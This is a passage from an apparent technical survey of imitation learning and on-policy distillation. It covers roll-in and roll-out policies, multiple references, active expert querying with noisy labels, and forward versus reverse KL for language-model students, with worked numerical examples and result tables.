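The parsers still had supervision when the reference was bad. Every roll-out in every column of the table was scored against the correct tree, so even the parser trained with arbitrary actions learned from exact losses. LOLS can replace an expert that knows what to do next, but it still needs a way to judge the finished output. It also needs scores for many outputs for the same input, which is impossible when the scores come from users who see only one.

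Mixing reference and learner roll-outs, as LOLS does, reduced accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. With learner roll-ins, 95.61% of tags were correct using reference roll-outs and 94.13% using LOLS, which is about a third more errors. Under Hamming loss, a reference roll-out measures exactly the loss from the tag being tried, while a learner roll-out also includes the learner's later mistakes. Chang and colleagues write that LOLS significantly outperforms SEARN on all tasks, but SEARN scored higher on this one, at 94.88%.

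A third task was to sort network intrusions into five classes through a short series of yes-or-no choices. When the learner rolled in, the average cost was 0.266 or 0.267 with every roll-out policy, even a bad reference. The choice of roll-out policy may have mattered little because so few decisions remain after any action. When a bad reference did both the roll-in and the roll-out, the average cost was 1.670.

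SEARN's low parsing scores do not show the effect of its roll-outs alone, because SEARN also rolled in with a mixture of policies and trained in batches, while LOLS updated its learner after every example.

These results suggest rolling in with the learner and rolling out with the reference if it is known to be optimal, or with a mixture of the two otherwise.

### The cost of trying every action

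The tagger chose among 45 tags, so LOLS completes $20 \times 45 = 900$ outputs for a 20-word sentence. These completions involve 8,550 further decisions, compared with 20 for tagging the sentence once. A 40-word sentence needs twice as many completions but about four times as many decisions, because each completion is also longer. When a program can calculate the reference's cost-to-go directly, it only has to run the roll-outs that use the learner.

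SEARNN, the version that Leblond and colleagues developed for recurrent neural networks, reduces the number of completions by trying only some of the tokens. It turns the measured costs $c(a)$ into target probabilities:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{-\alpha c(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\alpha c(a')}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, three tokens with costs of 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates probability on the token with the lowest cost. The network takes one gradient step towards these targets for each small batch of examples.

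When SEARNN tries only a sample of tokens, the sample always includes the correct one. SEARNN also computes the learner's probabilities over the sampled tokens alone, so the update does not lower the probabilities of untested tokens. Leblond and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the sample, including uniform sampling and taking the learner's top choices. With the target probabilities above, the best method was to sample from the learner's probabilities after raising those of unlikely tokens.

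| Task | Teacher forcing | SEARNN, every token | SEARNN, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, letter errors | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Spelling correction, 30% of letters corrupted | 19.3% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Spelling correction, 50% of letters corrupted | 41.9% | 38.1% | 37.1% |

The spelling scores are edit distances as a percentage of the text's length. Both SEARNN columns use the learner for the roll-in and a mixture for the roll-outs. Sampling 5 tokens instead of trying all 26 letters (or all 43 characters in the spelling task) kept the full improvement and made training about five times faster. The roll-in also mattered. When the reference did the roll-in and the learner did the roll-out, the edit distance on the more heavily corrupted text rose to 43.2%, worse than with teacher forcing.

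Translation needs sampling even more. With an English vocabulary of 22,822 words, trying every word at 20 positions would take 456,440 completions. Leblond and colleagues tried 25 words per position, or 500 completions. Fifteen were the learner's top choices, and ten came from nearby positions in the reference translation, because skipping and repeating words are common mistakes. The reference policy finished a translation by appending each possible ending of the correct translation and keeping the one with the best word overlap. SEARNN raised the BLEU score from 24.8 to 26.8, or from 27.4 to 28.2 when both it and the baseline used dropout, a standard technique against overfitting.

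These translation results came from rolling in with the reference, against the usual advice, because rolling in with the learner had worked poorly. Leblond and colleagues suggest that their reference may have been too weak to give useful costs after a bad beginning. Another possibility is that learning from the learner's own states was harder. The theory guarantees a good result if the learner does well on its training examples, but the choice of roll-in also affects how hard those examples are. Testing both roll-ins therefore makes sense when the learner is still bad and the reference is only a heuristic.

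Leblond and colleagues point to two further ways to reduce computation, both from a 2016 paper by Goodman, Vlachos and Naradowsky. One is to run roll-outs only at positions where the learner is uncertain. The other is to let the learner take a fixed number of steps before the reference completes the roll-out, which could stop computation from growing quadratically with length.

### Separating the two finishers

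Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, adapt LOLS to language models and criticise its random choice between the reference and the learned policy to finish each sequence. LOLS is guaranteed both to beat the reference and to reach a local optimum only if the best action when one policy finishes the sequence is nearly always good when the other does. Conflict between the two policies over which action is best also keeps $\delta_N$ from shrinking to zero.

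In the early rounds of their D²LOLS, the learner starts each text and the reference finishes it, as in AggreVaTe. In later rounds the learner finishes every text, but the reference starts some of them. Rolling in with the reference is less dangerous here than in the two-decision example, because the learner still writes some texts from the beginning. The reference's partial texts can also lead the learner to good states that it would rarely find alone.

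The reference in these experiments was the fine-tuned model from which training started. On a task of writing positive film reviews, D²LOLS reached a sentiment score of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for LOLS and 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. But PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no reference roll-ins or roll-outs, also reached 0.97. On a task of writing sentences from given words, D²LOLS beat PPO by about 1% or less. The evidence that using the reference improves on ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore weak, at least when training starts from a copy of the same model.

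More recent papers return to the question of which policy completes the output, in a setting where a larger teacher model recommends each next token and a student model writes the text. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that moving the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's can lower the student's expected reward when the teacher prefers tokens after which the student does badly.

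Suppose, for example, that a student uses a short method half the time and a long one the other half. It solves the problem 20% of the time with the short method and 60% with the long one, for an average of 40%. The teacher prefers the short method and almost never fails with it. If the student shifts slightly towards the teacher's preference and uses the short method 60% of the time, its success rate falls to 36%.

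*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting the teacher's recommendations by the student's advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the student's average when the student finishes the task itself. In the example, the long method has an advantage of +20 points and the short one −20 points. With these weights, a small enough update cannot lower the expected reward, and the student can in principle surpass the teacher.

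Surpassing the teacher is still difficult in practice. *Residual Advantage* (2026) trained students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, combining rewards for correct answers with guidance from a teacher with 8 billion. Rewards alone raised the students' scores by 12 to 15 points, and the guidance added another 1.7 to 5.0 points, depending on the variant. The best student still finished 5.4 points below the teacher. Students that only imitated the teacher reached 62% and 79% of its score.

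The strongest model is not always the best one to finish outputs. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores each step of a solution partly by how much it helps a separate "prover" model. The prover is useful only if its success depends on which step the student, the model being trained, took. A very strong prover might recover from almost any step, and a very weak one might fail after all of them. When the student is weak, the paper recommends using the student itself as the prover, with several attempts per problem and only the best one kept.

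### Learning from several references

A project may have several reference policies, each good in different situations, such as one scheduling rule that works well on quiet days and another that works well on busy ones. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) shows why the obvious ways of combining them can fail. Choosing between them at random does badly if one is bad. Multiplying their action probabilities fails if two references always choose different actions, because every action then gets a probability of zero.

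Picking the reference policy with the best average result can also earn much less reward than switching between policies. In one example, one reference always goes left and another always goes right, and each gets a reward of 1/2. Switching between them once gives 3/4, and switching twice gives the maximum of 1.

Their solution is to compare the references separately in each state. Let $V^k(s)$ be the expected loss if reference $k$ finishes from state $s$. (Cheng and colleagues use rewards, so they take a maximum where the formulas here take a minimum.) The benchmark is the lowest expected loss that any single reference can reach from that state, and the improved policy takes the action that leads to the state with the lowest benchmark:

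$$f(s)=\min_k V^k(s), \qquad \pi(s)=\arg\min_a f(s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the state after action $a$. This policy does at least as well as every reference from every state. Whichever reference is best in state $s$ has some action that keeps its own expected loss from rising, so the best available action cannot raise $f$ either. The same holds at each later step, and at the end of the output $f$ is simply the loss.

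A simpler rule is to follow whichever reference has the lowest expected loss in the current state. This also does at least as well as every reference, but if one reference is best everywhere, the rule only copies it, while looking one action ahead can improve on it. Cheng and colleagues give examples in which each rule beats the other. This happens because both rules estimate future loss as if a single reference would take all the remaining actions, but then keep switching between references.

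In structured prediction a program can return to any partial output, so it can run every reference from the same state and compare the losses, but with three references the 900 completions for a 20-word sentence become 2,700. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, learns to predict the results instead. In each round, the learner starts an episode and a randomly chosen reference finishes it. MAMBA uses the result to train a model of that reference's $V^k$. The learner then completes an episode alone, and MAMBA updates the learner using the best of the predicted values in each state. A setting $\lambda$ determines how far ahead the learner's own results count. At $\lambda = 0$ MAMBA is AggreVaTe extended to several references, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

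Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with one, two, four or eight reference policies, all of them partly trained networks. Adding references that were worse overall than the best one tended to speed up learning. The benefit was smaller on the more complex tasks, where the same amount of experience had to train more value models. None of the tasks involved structured prediction, and the references were weak but not random.

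MAMBA picks the reference for each roll-out at random, whereas *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) selects it actively. Neither method helps much once the learner has overtaken all its references, since both may continue to imitate them. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) therefore imitates a reference only in states where the reference outperforms the learner, and uses reinforcement learning elsewhere.

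References can also differ in cost. Gawas and colleagues describe a method in which several suboptimal policies label the early decisions of a planning problem, where finding the best action in hindsight takes a lot of computation. In another method, an expensive expert provides the first demonstrations and a simpler expert adds more.

### Several teachers for one language model

Developers of language models now often train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine them in one student. Averaging the specialists' parameters often improves one domain at the expense of another. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes a text and a specialist scores each token. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that several frontier developers use this method. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five specialists, for software engineering, general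 agent tasks, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge.

The usual way of choosing a teacher is much simpler than MAMBA's. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), for example, each prompt is labelled as mathematics, code or instruction following, and the specialist for that domain scores the whole text. This avoids estimating each teacher's cost-to-go, but it assumes that one teacher is best for the whole text. A mathematics specialist may not be the best teacher for the part of an answer that has to follow a formatting instruction. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) lists choosing a teacher for each token among several refinements.

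*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) keeps the domain labels but also has the other teachers score the same text. It strengthens the correction on a token when they agree with the assigned teacher and weakens it when they disagree. This gained more than 5 percentage points when the teachers conflicted strongly. However, the teachers can agree and still be wrong, and none of these scores measures whether the student can finish well after the recommended token.

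The student may also not learn everything its teachers can do. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that how much of the teachers' ability the student recovers depends strongly on its starting point, and that a good initial benchmark score does not reliably indicate a good starting point. They start from an average of the specialist teachers and, during training, add more of any specialist whose abilities the student has not picked up.

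*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared this kind of training with imitation of recorded teacher outputs, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters. With teachers of the same size, all methods recovered about 95% to 98% of the teachers' performance. With teachers of 8 billion parameters, the results on a set of agent tasks were very different:

| Training method | Teachers' performance recovered | Loss on other tasks |
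|---|---|---|
| Recorded teacher outputs | 99.3% | 14.8 points |
| Student's own outputs, scored by teachers | 73.3% | 3.3 points |

Training on the student's own outputs preserved its other abilities much better but transferred far less of the larger teachers' abilities. A developer who needs only the specialist teachers' tasks may therefore do better by training on recorded teacher outputs, even when the teachers are available to answer queries.

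## Using few expert labels and handling noisy ones

DAgger asks the expert about every state the learner visits. For a tagger, ten rounds over 1,000 sentences of 20 words require 200,000 answers. A program that looks up tags gives them almost at once, but a linguist who spends five seconds on each would need about 280 hours. Most of the answers would also teach the learner little, since even a half-trained tagger gets most words right. A linguist or a large language model also sometimes gives wrong answers. Anyone training with such an expert has to decide which states to ask about and how far to trust the answers.

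### Asking when the learner is unsure

Active DAgger asks mainly in states where the learner is unsure. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, measure certainty by the margin $z$, the gap between the scores of the learner's best and second-best actions. The learner asks for a label with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+z}$$

where $b > 0$ sets how freely it asks. With $b = 0.5$, a margin of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.5/1 = 50%, and a margin of 4.5 gives 0.5/5 = 10%. A 20-word sentence with five words at the smaller margin and 15 at the larger one would need four questions on average. (One sentence in the paper describes the rule the wrong way round, with the probability falling to zero when the learner is very uncertain. The formula does the opposite.)

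The probability of querying the expert never reaches zero, so queries can still reveal confident mistakes that a strict cut-off would miss. The right value of $b$ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score leaves the learner's decisions unchanged but makes queries less frequent.

Besides uncertainty, Gawas and colleagues suggest querying the expert when a state is unfamiliar or when the answer should improve performance, and they list the choice of trigger among the open problems in combinatorial optimisation. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes two older variants of DAgger: SafeDAgger queries the expert where it predicts that the learner will deviate from the expert, and ThriftyDAgger aims for a set number of interventions. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) bases its queries on how well the existing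 data cover the states the learner visits. It calibrates its threshold on unlabelled states, so the user can choose the expected query rate in advance, whereas with $b$ the total number of queries becomes clear only during training.

### LEAQI adds a free heuristic

When a learner is uncertain about a label, it can sometimes get the answer from a source that takes less effort to consult than the expert. For example, a tagger might have to mark the names in a sentence saying that Clarence Ellis "worked at Bell Labs". A list of known names correctly labels "Labs" as part of an organisation but fails to label "Ellis" as a person. An ideal system would accept the list's label for "Labs" and ask the expert about "Ellis".

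Brantley and colleagues' algorithm, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), tries to do this with a second classifier. The difference classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic. For each sentence, LEAQI does the following:

1. Let the learner tag the whole sentence alone. Mixing in the expert, as DAgger can, would require more queries.
2. At each word, use $b/(b+z)$ to decide whether to collect a label at all.
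3. If so, look up the heuristic's label and predict whether the expert would disagree with it.
4. If the prediction is "agree", add the heuristic's label to the training data as if it came from the expert.
5. If the prediction is "disagree", query the expert and add the expert's label. Also record whether the two labels really differed.
6. Retrain the learner and the difference classifier.

At the start, the difference classifier always predicts disagreement, so the first labels all come from the expert.

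The weakness of step 4 is that wrong "agree" predictions go uncorrected. The algorithm doesn't query the expert, so the heuristic's wrong label enters the training data and the difference classifier gets no feedback on its error. A wrong "disagree" only causes an unnecessary query, and the expert's answer exposes the error.

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. The remedy is to taste some apples that look bad. An algorithm called STAP does so with probability

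$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{t}}$$

where $t$ is the number of apples tasted so far and $m$ is the number of mistakes found. In LEAQI, tasting means querying the expert despite a prediction of "agree". After 100 checks that turned up three mistakes, the probability is $\sqrt{4/100}$, or 20%. If the next 300 checks find no more mistakes, it falls to 10%.

LEAQI keeps a separate count for each label the heuristic gives. When some labels are far more common than others, it checks the common ones more often. In name tagging, most words are not names, so the label "not a name" is nearly always right, and the exceptions are the names the heuristic missed. If "not a name" makes up 90% of the recorded comparisons, the published formula raises a 20% chance of a check to about 85%. The extra checks reduce the number of expert labels LEAQI saves, but they let fewer wrong labels through.

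### Results on three labelling tasks

Brantley and colleagues tested LEAQI on three tasks with heuristics of very different quality. A heuristic's precision is the share of its marks that are correct, and its recall is the share of the true names or phrases that it finds.

| Task | Training examples | Tags | Heuristic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 14,987 | 5 | Matching against a list of known names | Precision 88%, recall 27% |
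| Key phrases in English scientific text | 2,809 | 2 | A program that extracts phrases without training labels | Precision 20%, recall 44% |
| Parts of speech in modern Greek | 1,662 | 17 | A small dictionary taken from Wiktionary | Covers 10% of words, 67% correct on those |

The learner was a final layer trained on top of a fixed BERT language model in one pass through the data. Asking the expert only when the learner was unsure beat ordinary DAgger on all three tasks for the same number of queries. The advantage was largest for key phrases and small for names. LEAQI needed the fewest queries. A simpler way to use a heuristic is to give its label to the learner as an extra input feature, but this worked less well than LEAQI for key phrases and parts of speech, and did not help for names.

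Apple tasting was essential on the name and key phrase tasks. Without it, the learner improved faster at first but levelled off at a much lower score, because undetected wrong labels had biased its training data. Apple tasting made little difference on the Greek task.

On name tagging, LEAQI learned quickly from few queries but never quite matched active DAgger, which ignores the heuristic. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the difference classifier became too confident too early, especially about the label "not a name", and that a known mismatch between the development and test data contributed.

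They also replaced the heuristic with one that picked labels at random. LEAQI still did no worse than active DAgger on any task, because the difference classifier soon learned to ignore the heuristic. But random labels are easy to detect with a few expert comparisons, since with five tags they are wrong 80% of the time in every kind of state. When a heuristic is usually right and wrong only in particular kinds of state, its errors are harder to detect.

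The expert in all these experiments was a program that returned the best label for the task's score, and the experiments measured its effort by the number of words it labelled. A human annotator also has to read the sentence, and Brantley and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reading adds a fixed amount of effort. Asking about one word in each of 20 sentences may therefore take much longer than asking about 20 words in a single sentence. In practice, it may be better to pick the sentences with the most uncertain words and ask about several words in each.

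Choosing the settings is also difficult. Brantley and colleagues tuned theirs on the labelled data for name tagging. They call this somewhat optimistic, since a real project starts without those labels. They also warn that with only two tags, the difference classifier can be as hard to train as the tagger itself. In that case, knowing the heuristic's tag and whether it is wrong is the same as knowing the correct tag.

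### Random errors and systematic ones

So far we have assumed that the expert is always right. More queries can make up for some kinds of expert mistakes but not others.

Suppose two annotators tag football reports and each mislabels 10% of the words. One is careless and makes each mistake independently at random, while the other is misinformed and labels every club named after a city as a place. The table shows how many words end up with the wrong label if we ask the same annotator about each word several times and take the majority answer.

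| Answers per word | Careless annotator | Misinformed annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% |

Taking the majority of five answers removes over 90% of the careless annotator's mistakes but none of the misinformed annotator's. The misinformed annotator gives the same answer to a question every time, so agreement between repeated answers is not evidence that they are right. Repetition can even increase errors. If an annotator picks the wrong label for a word 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong 68% of the time.

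Much the same happens in training even when no question is repeated. A learner that sees many similar words in effect averages their labels, so random mistakes tend to cancel as the data grow, but it learns systematic mistakes because they form a pattern. Detecting systematic mistakes takes a different source of information, such as a second expert with different habits or a score for the finished output.

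The list of names used as a heuristic in the LEAQI experiments systematically missed names. In a text of 1,000 words, 100 of them in names, a heuristic with the same precision and recall would miss 73 of the 100 and wrongly mark about four other words. It would label about 92% of the words correctly, but 73 of its about 77 errors would be missed names. LEAQI can correct for this bias because it compares the heuristic with the expert, but it cannot detect a bias in the expert.

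### Guarantees with a noisy expert

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) addresses random errors. In its model, the expert draws each answer from a probability distribution that depends on the state. The goal is to match the policy that always takes the expert's most likely action. The expert's margin is the probability of that action minus that of the next most likely one. An expert who answers N 70% of the time and V 30% of the time has a margin of 0.4.

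Their query rule is easiest to see with two actions. Let $f(s)$ be the learner's estimate of how much more likely the expert is to answer N than V in state $s$. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the furthest that any model still consistent with the answers so far could be from that estimate. The learner queries the expert only if

$$|f(s)| \leq \Delta(s)$$

If $f(s) = 0.4$ and $\Delta(s) = 0.2$, the plausible values run from 0.2 to 0.6. All of them favour N, so the learner doesn't query the expert. If $\Delta(s) = 0.5$, the plausible values run from −0.1 to 0.9, and the expert's answer could change the decision. Active DAgger treats the two cases alike because it uses the estimate without accounting for how well the data support it.

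RAVIOLI, their imitation learning algorithm, applies this rule at each of the $T$ decisions in an output. Suppose that the expert's margin is always above $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert's most likely actions lead to, and that the learner has a finite set $\mathcal F$ of possible models for each position. Then the learner's total regret, added up over all training outputs, is at most of order

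$$\frac{T^2 \ln|\mathcal F|}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The total hardly grows with the number of outputs, so the average regret per output shrinks towards zero. Halving the expert's margin multiplies the bound by four.

The bound on the number of queries is the same expression times the eluder dimension of the models. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of states in which a model that fits all the earlier answers can still be clearly wrong about the next one. For linear models it is about the number of features, but for a finite set of models it can be nearly as large as the set. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, so for certain sets of models no rule can save many queries without giving up accuracy.

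The expert needs a clear preference only in states that its own most likely actions lead to. This is realistic for people, since a driver usually knows what to do on an ordinary road but may hesitate in an emergency that only a bad learner would cause. A direct extension of DAgger's analysis would require clear preferences in every state the learner might reach.

Recordings of a noisy expert are much less useful. In the worst case, a learner that cannot ask questions needs a number of recordings proportional to $2^T$, even if the expert's most likely action always leads the next by at least 25 percentage points. Sriraman and colleagues found similar exponential growth when the recordings contain random errors. Roll-outs by a noisy expert, as in AggreVaTe, have the same weakness.

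These guarantees cover only random errors. If the expert's most likely answer is wrong, RAVIOLI learns the wrong answer. The experiments are also small. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed as well as methods that query the expert at every step, while making far fewer queries.

### Dropping labels the learner can't fit

Sometimes correct labels have the same effect as noise on a learner. In *Noise reduction and targeted exploration in imitation learning for Abstract Meaning Representation*, Goodman, Vlachos and Naradowsky trained a parser that turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and the relations between them. Their expert was a set of rules with access to the correct graph, and its output scored 0.94 out of 1. The parser's features were a bigger problem than the expert's errors, because two states could have nearly the same features even when the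 expert used the correct graph to choose different actions in them. Goodman and colleagues removed some of the labels, whereas coaching deals with a similar difficulty by changing them.

Their filter, the α-bound, permanently drops a training example once the classifier has misclassified it α times. The strictest setting, α = 1, worked best. The table gives F-scores, which combine precision and recall, for three types of linear classifier.

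| Classifier | Cloning | Cloning, α = 1 | DAgger | DAgger, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AROW | 66.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Passive-aggressive | 66.7 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Perceptron | 65.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 68.6 |

Without the filter, DAgger improved on behaviour cloning by 0.1 to 1.1 points. With the filter applied to both, the gain was 1.2 to 3.3 points. The filter did little to improve cloning. DAgger may need it more because it adds states that follow the parser's own mistakes, where partial graphs are especially hard to describe with simple features. *UCL+Sheffield at SemEval-2016 Task 8* (Goodman, Vlachos and Naradowsky, 2016) describes a related system, entered in a competition, that scored 63.7 without the filter, 64.9 with α = 2 and 65.5 with α = 1.

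Roll-outs added noise of their own because they mixed the expert and the learner step by step, as SEARN's do, so the same action could lead to very different final graphs. Goodman and colleagues' shortcut for long roll-outs, in which the expert takes over after a few of the learner's steps, also made the action costs less noisy. With more learner steps in later rounds, the shortcut raised the score from 68.2 to 71.1. Training with roll-outs took 80 to 100 times as much computation as DAgger, so the filter is the obvious thing to try first.

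The α-bound cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is rare or difficult, so it may discard the examples the learner most needs. It also leaves systematic errors in place, because the classifier soon learns to predict them and its predictions then match the wrong labels. Combining the α-bound with active DAgger looks especially doubtful, because active DAgger requests labels in states where the learner is unsure, and the α-bound is most likely to discard those labels.

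### Large models as expensive experts

A large model used as the expert is costly to query and can make both random and systematic errors. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, train a small policy to play simple visual games with advice from a 27-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Their method, SAGE, queries the large model when the small policy is unsure which action to take, meaning that the entropy of its action probabilities exceeds a threshold. The policy carries out the suggested action and learns to imitate it. When it acts alone, it learns from the game's rewards by reinforcement learning.

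SAGE queried the large model on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps in the six main games. The table shows the returns, which can reach at most 10 in EZPoints and 1 in CardMaze. Qwen and Gemma are the two large models.

| Game | Teacher | Small policy, no teacher | Teacher playing alone | Small policy trained with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze | Qwen | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| EZPoints | Qwen | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
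| EZPoints | Gemma | 0.000 | −3.400 | 10.000 |
| Fetch | Qwen | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| LavaGap | Qwen | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 |
| LavaGap | Random actions | 0.945 | – | 0.000 |

A teacher that can't win a game may still give useful advice. In CardMaze, a reward comes only after five correct choices in a row. Qwen never managed this alone, but its partly correct advice led the small policy to rewards, which the policy then learned to collect every time. In EZPoints, Gemma played much worse than Qwen but taught much better, which shows that a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well it teaches. A short training run with each candidate may be the only reliable way to choose a teacher.

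Bad advice can also make a policy fail where it would have succeeded alone, as happened in LavaGap. Bonetta and colleagues tried giving more weight to advice that led to higher rewards, but found no consistent benefit over imitating all of it. They say SAGE is not designed to withstand systematically misleading teachers. The figures average the best result from each of three runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

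High entropy shows that the learner is unsure, but the teacher may not have a better action to offer. Entropy can also be high because several actions are equally good. *When and What to Teach*, which trains agents to use websites, therefore uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher can correct the current failure, and allocates its budget based on that estimate.

In other 2026 work, *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (Chen, Su and colleagues) selects which of a student language model's answers a larger teacher should score. It concentrates on problems that the student solves only some of the time. Among the failed attempts, it favours those during which the student's internal activity diverges for longest from that of a successful attempt. On six sets of mathematics problems, the students did about as well as when the teacher scored everything, although the teacher read only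 3.5% to 5.0% as many tokens. *BRIDGE* (2025) chooses examples before any teacher query. A smaller model estimates how hard each example is for it, and the teacher then explains a selection of difficult and varied ones.

The number of queries can be a misleading measure of how much computation a teacher model uses. *BAS-OPD* (2026) compared three ways of choosing a quarter of a model's answers for the teacher to score. Choosing by entropy favoured slightly longer answers and used 27.7% of the tokens needed to score everything, while a learned rule used 15.8%. But even with the learned rule, the teacher's computing time fell by only 16%, from 5,174 to 4,345 seconds, in a training run of roughly 50,000 seconds. The timings were not carefully controlled, but they suggest that it is worth measuring the teacher's share of total training time before building a system to reduce it.

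### How many steps should the expert take?

When the learner is an agent that works through a task in many steps, the expert can correct a single step, take over for a few steps, or finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares these options for language-model agents. Each student first learned from a larger teacher's complete demonstrations. It then attempted training tasks, and the teacher took over at a random point. A new student trained on both the demonstrations and the teacher's continuations. The alternative was to spend the money on additional complete demonstrations.

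| Task | Teacher steps per takeover | Gain over the first student | Gain over the best student trained on demonstrations alone | Teacher cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need searches (HotpotQA) | 2 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points | 20% |
| Command-line tasks (TB-Dev) | 3 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points | 83% |
| Household text game (ALFWorld) | Until the end | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | 5% |

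The savings are relative to the best student trained on demonstrations alone. That student trailed by 1.1 points on the household game, which could be chance, and by 5.4 points on the command-line test, which is also uncertain because the test has only 70 tasks. On the household game, stopping the teacher after five steps used 22% fewer tokens than letting it finish. Accuracy was 1.8 points lower, but that difference could also be chance.

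A single step from the teacher was usually too little. On the command-line tasks, using three steps raised the score by 7.8 points over using one and cost only 11% more. One step may not show how to recover from a mistake, while most of a full continuation covers states that the teacher created and the student is unlikely to reach.

Extra consecutive steps add little cost because the teacher reads the student's long history only once. Suppose reading a token costs 1 unit, rereading a stored one costs 0.1 and writing one costs 5. The history has 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 200 tokens of the teacher's text and 300 of response from the environment. Three consecutive steps then cost about 16,000 units, while one step from each of three different histories costs 33,000. When the teacher's text does not have to be carried out, single steps have the advantage that they can all run in parallel.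 In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, the teacher writes one next step for each of the student's partial solutions, and none of these queries depends on another.

It also helps to choose which of the student's attempts to continue before running the teacher. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested having the teacher continue only the student's failed attempts and keeping only the continuations that succeeded. This cut the teacher's cost by 30% on the search questions and 42% on the household game. With a well-chosen limit on the number of steps kept, accuracy was within 0.14 points of that from training on every full continuation. Continuing all attempts and then discarding the teacher's failures did not reduce the teacher's cost and had no clear effect on accuracy.

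Long continuations could be harmful even when they succeeded. On the search questions, keeping only the first three steps of each continuation removed just 1.6% of the training text but raised accuracy by 0.3 points. The longest continuations probably arose when the teacher had difficulty continuing from the student's faulty beginning, so their last steps were poor examples to imitate. The best number of steps differed between tasks, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it without testing.

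## Using a stronger language model as the expert

A language model can compute next-token probabilities for every position of a finished text in a single pass, which takes far less time than writing the text. A large model can therefore act as the expert in every state that a smaller one reaches. In on-policy distillation, the small model (the student) writes text and learns from the probabilities that the large model (the teacher) gives to each possible next token. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models trained this way. The teacher can also be a copy of the student that sees the correct answer, but in this section it is a separate, stronger model.

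### One round of on-policy distillation

Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a training prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer, and computes its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The training program measures how far the student's own probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and adds up the differences.
4. A gradient step reduces this total, treating the student's text as fixed.

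The next round starts with new answers from the updated student.

Step 3 usually uses one of the two directions of the KL divergence. If the teacher gives token $a$ the probability $p(a)$ and the student gives it $q(a)$, they are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "so", "thus" and "wait", and the student has just made a mistake in a calculation. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The student, which has not noticed anything wrong, gives them 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Then

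$$\text{forward} = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.09} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.01} \approx 1.19$$

$$\text{reverse} = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.09\ln\tfrac{0.09}{0.1} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.4} \approx 0.48$$

The next table shows how strongly a gradient step pushes each token's logit, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. The push is $p(a)-q(a)$ for forward KL and $q(a)\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)-\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right]$ for reverse KL.

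| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.400 | −0.095 |
| thus | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.010 | +0.053 |
| wait | 0.40 | 0.01 | +0.390 | +0.042 |

Forward and reverse KL both push "so" down and "wait" up, but forward KL pushes "wait" up about nine times as strongly. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a token the student almost never writes has little effect, however likely it is under the teacher.

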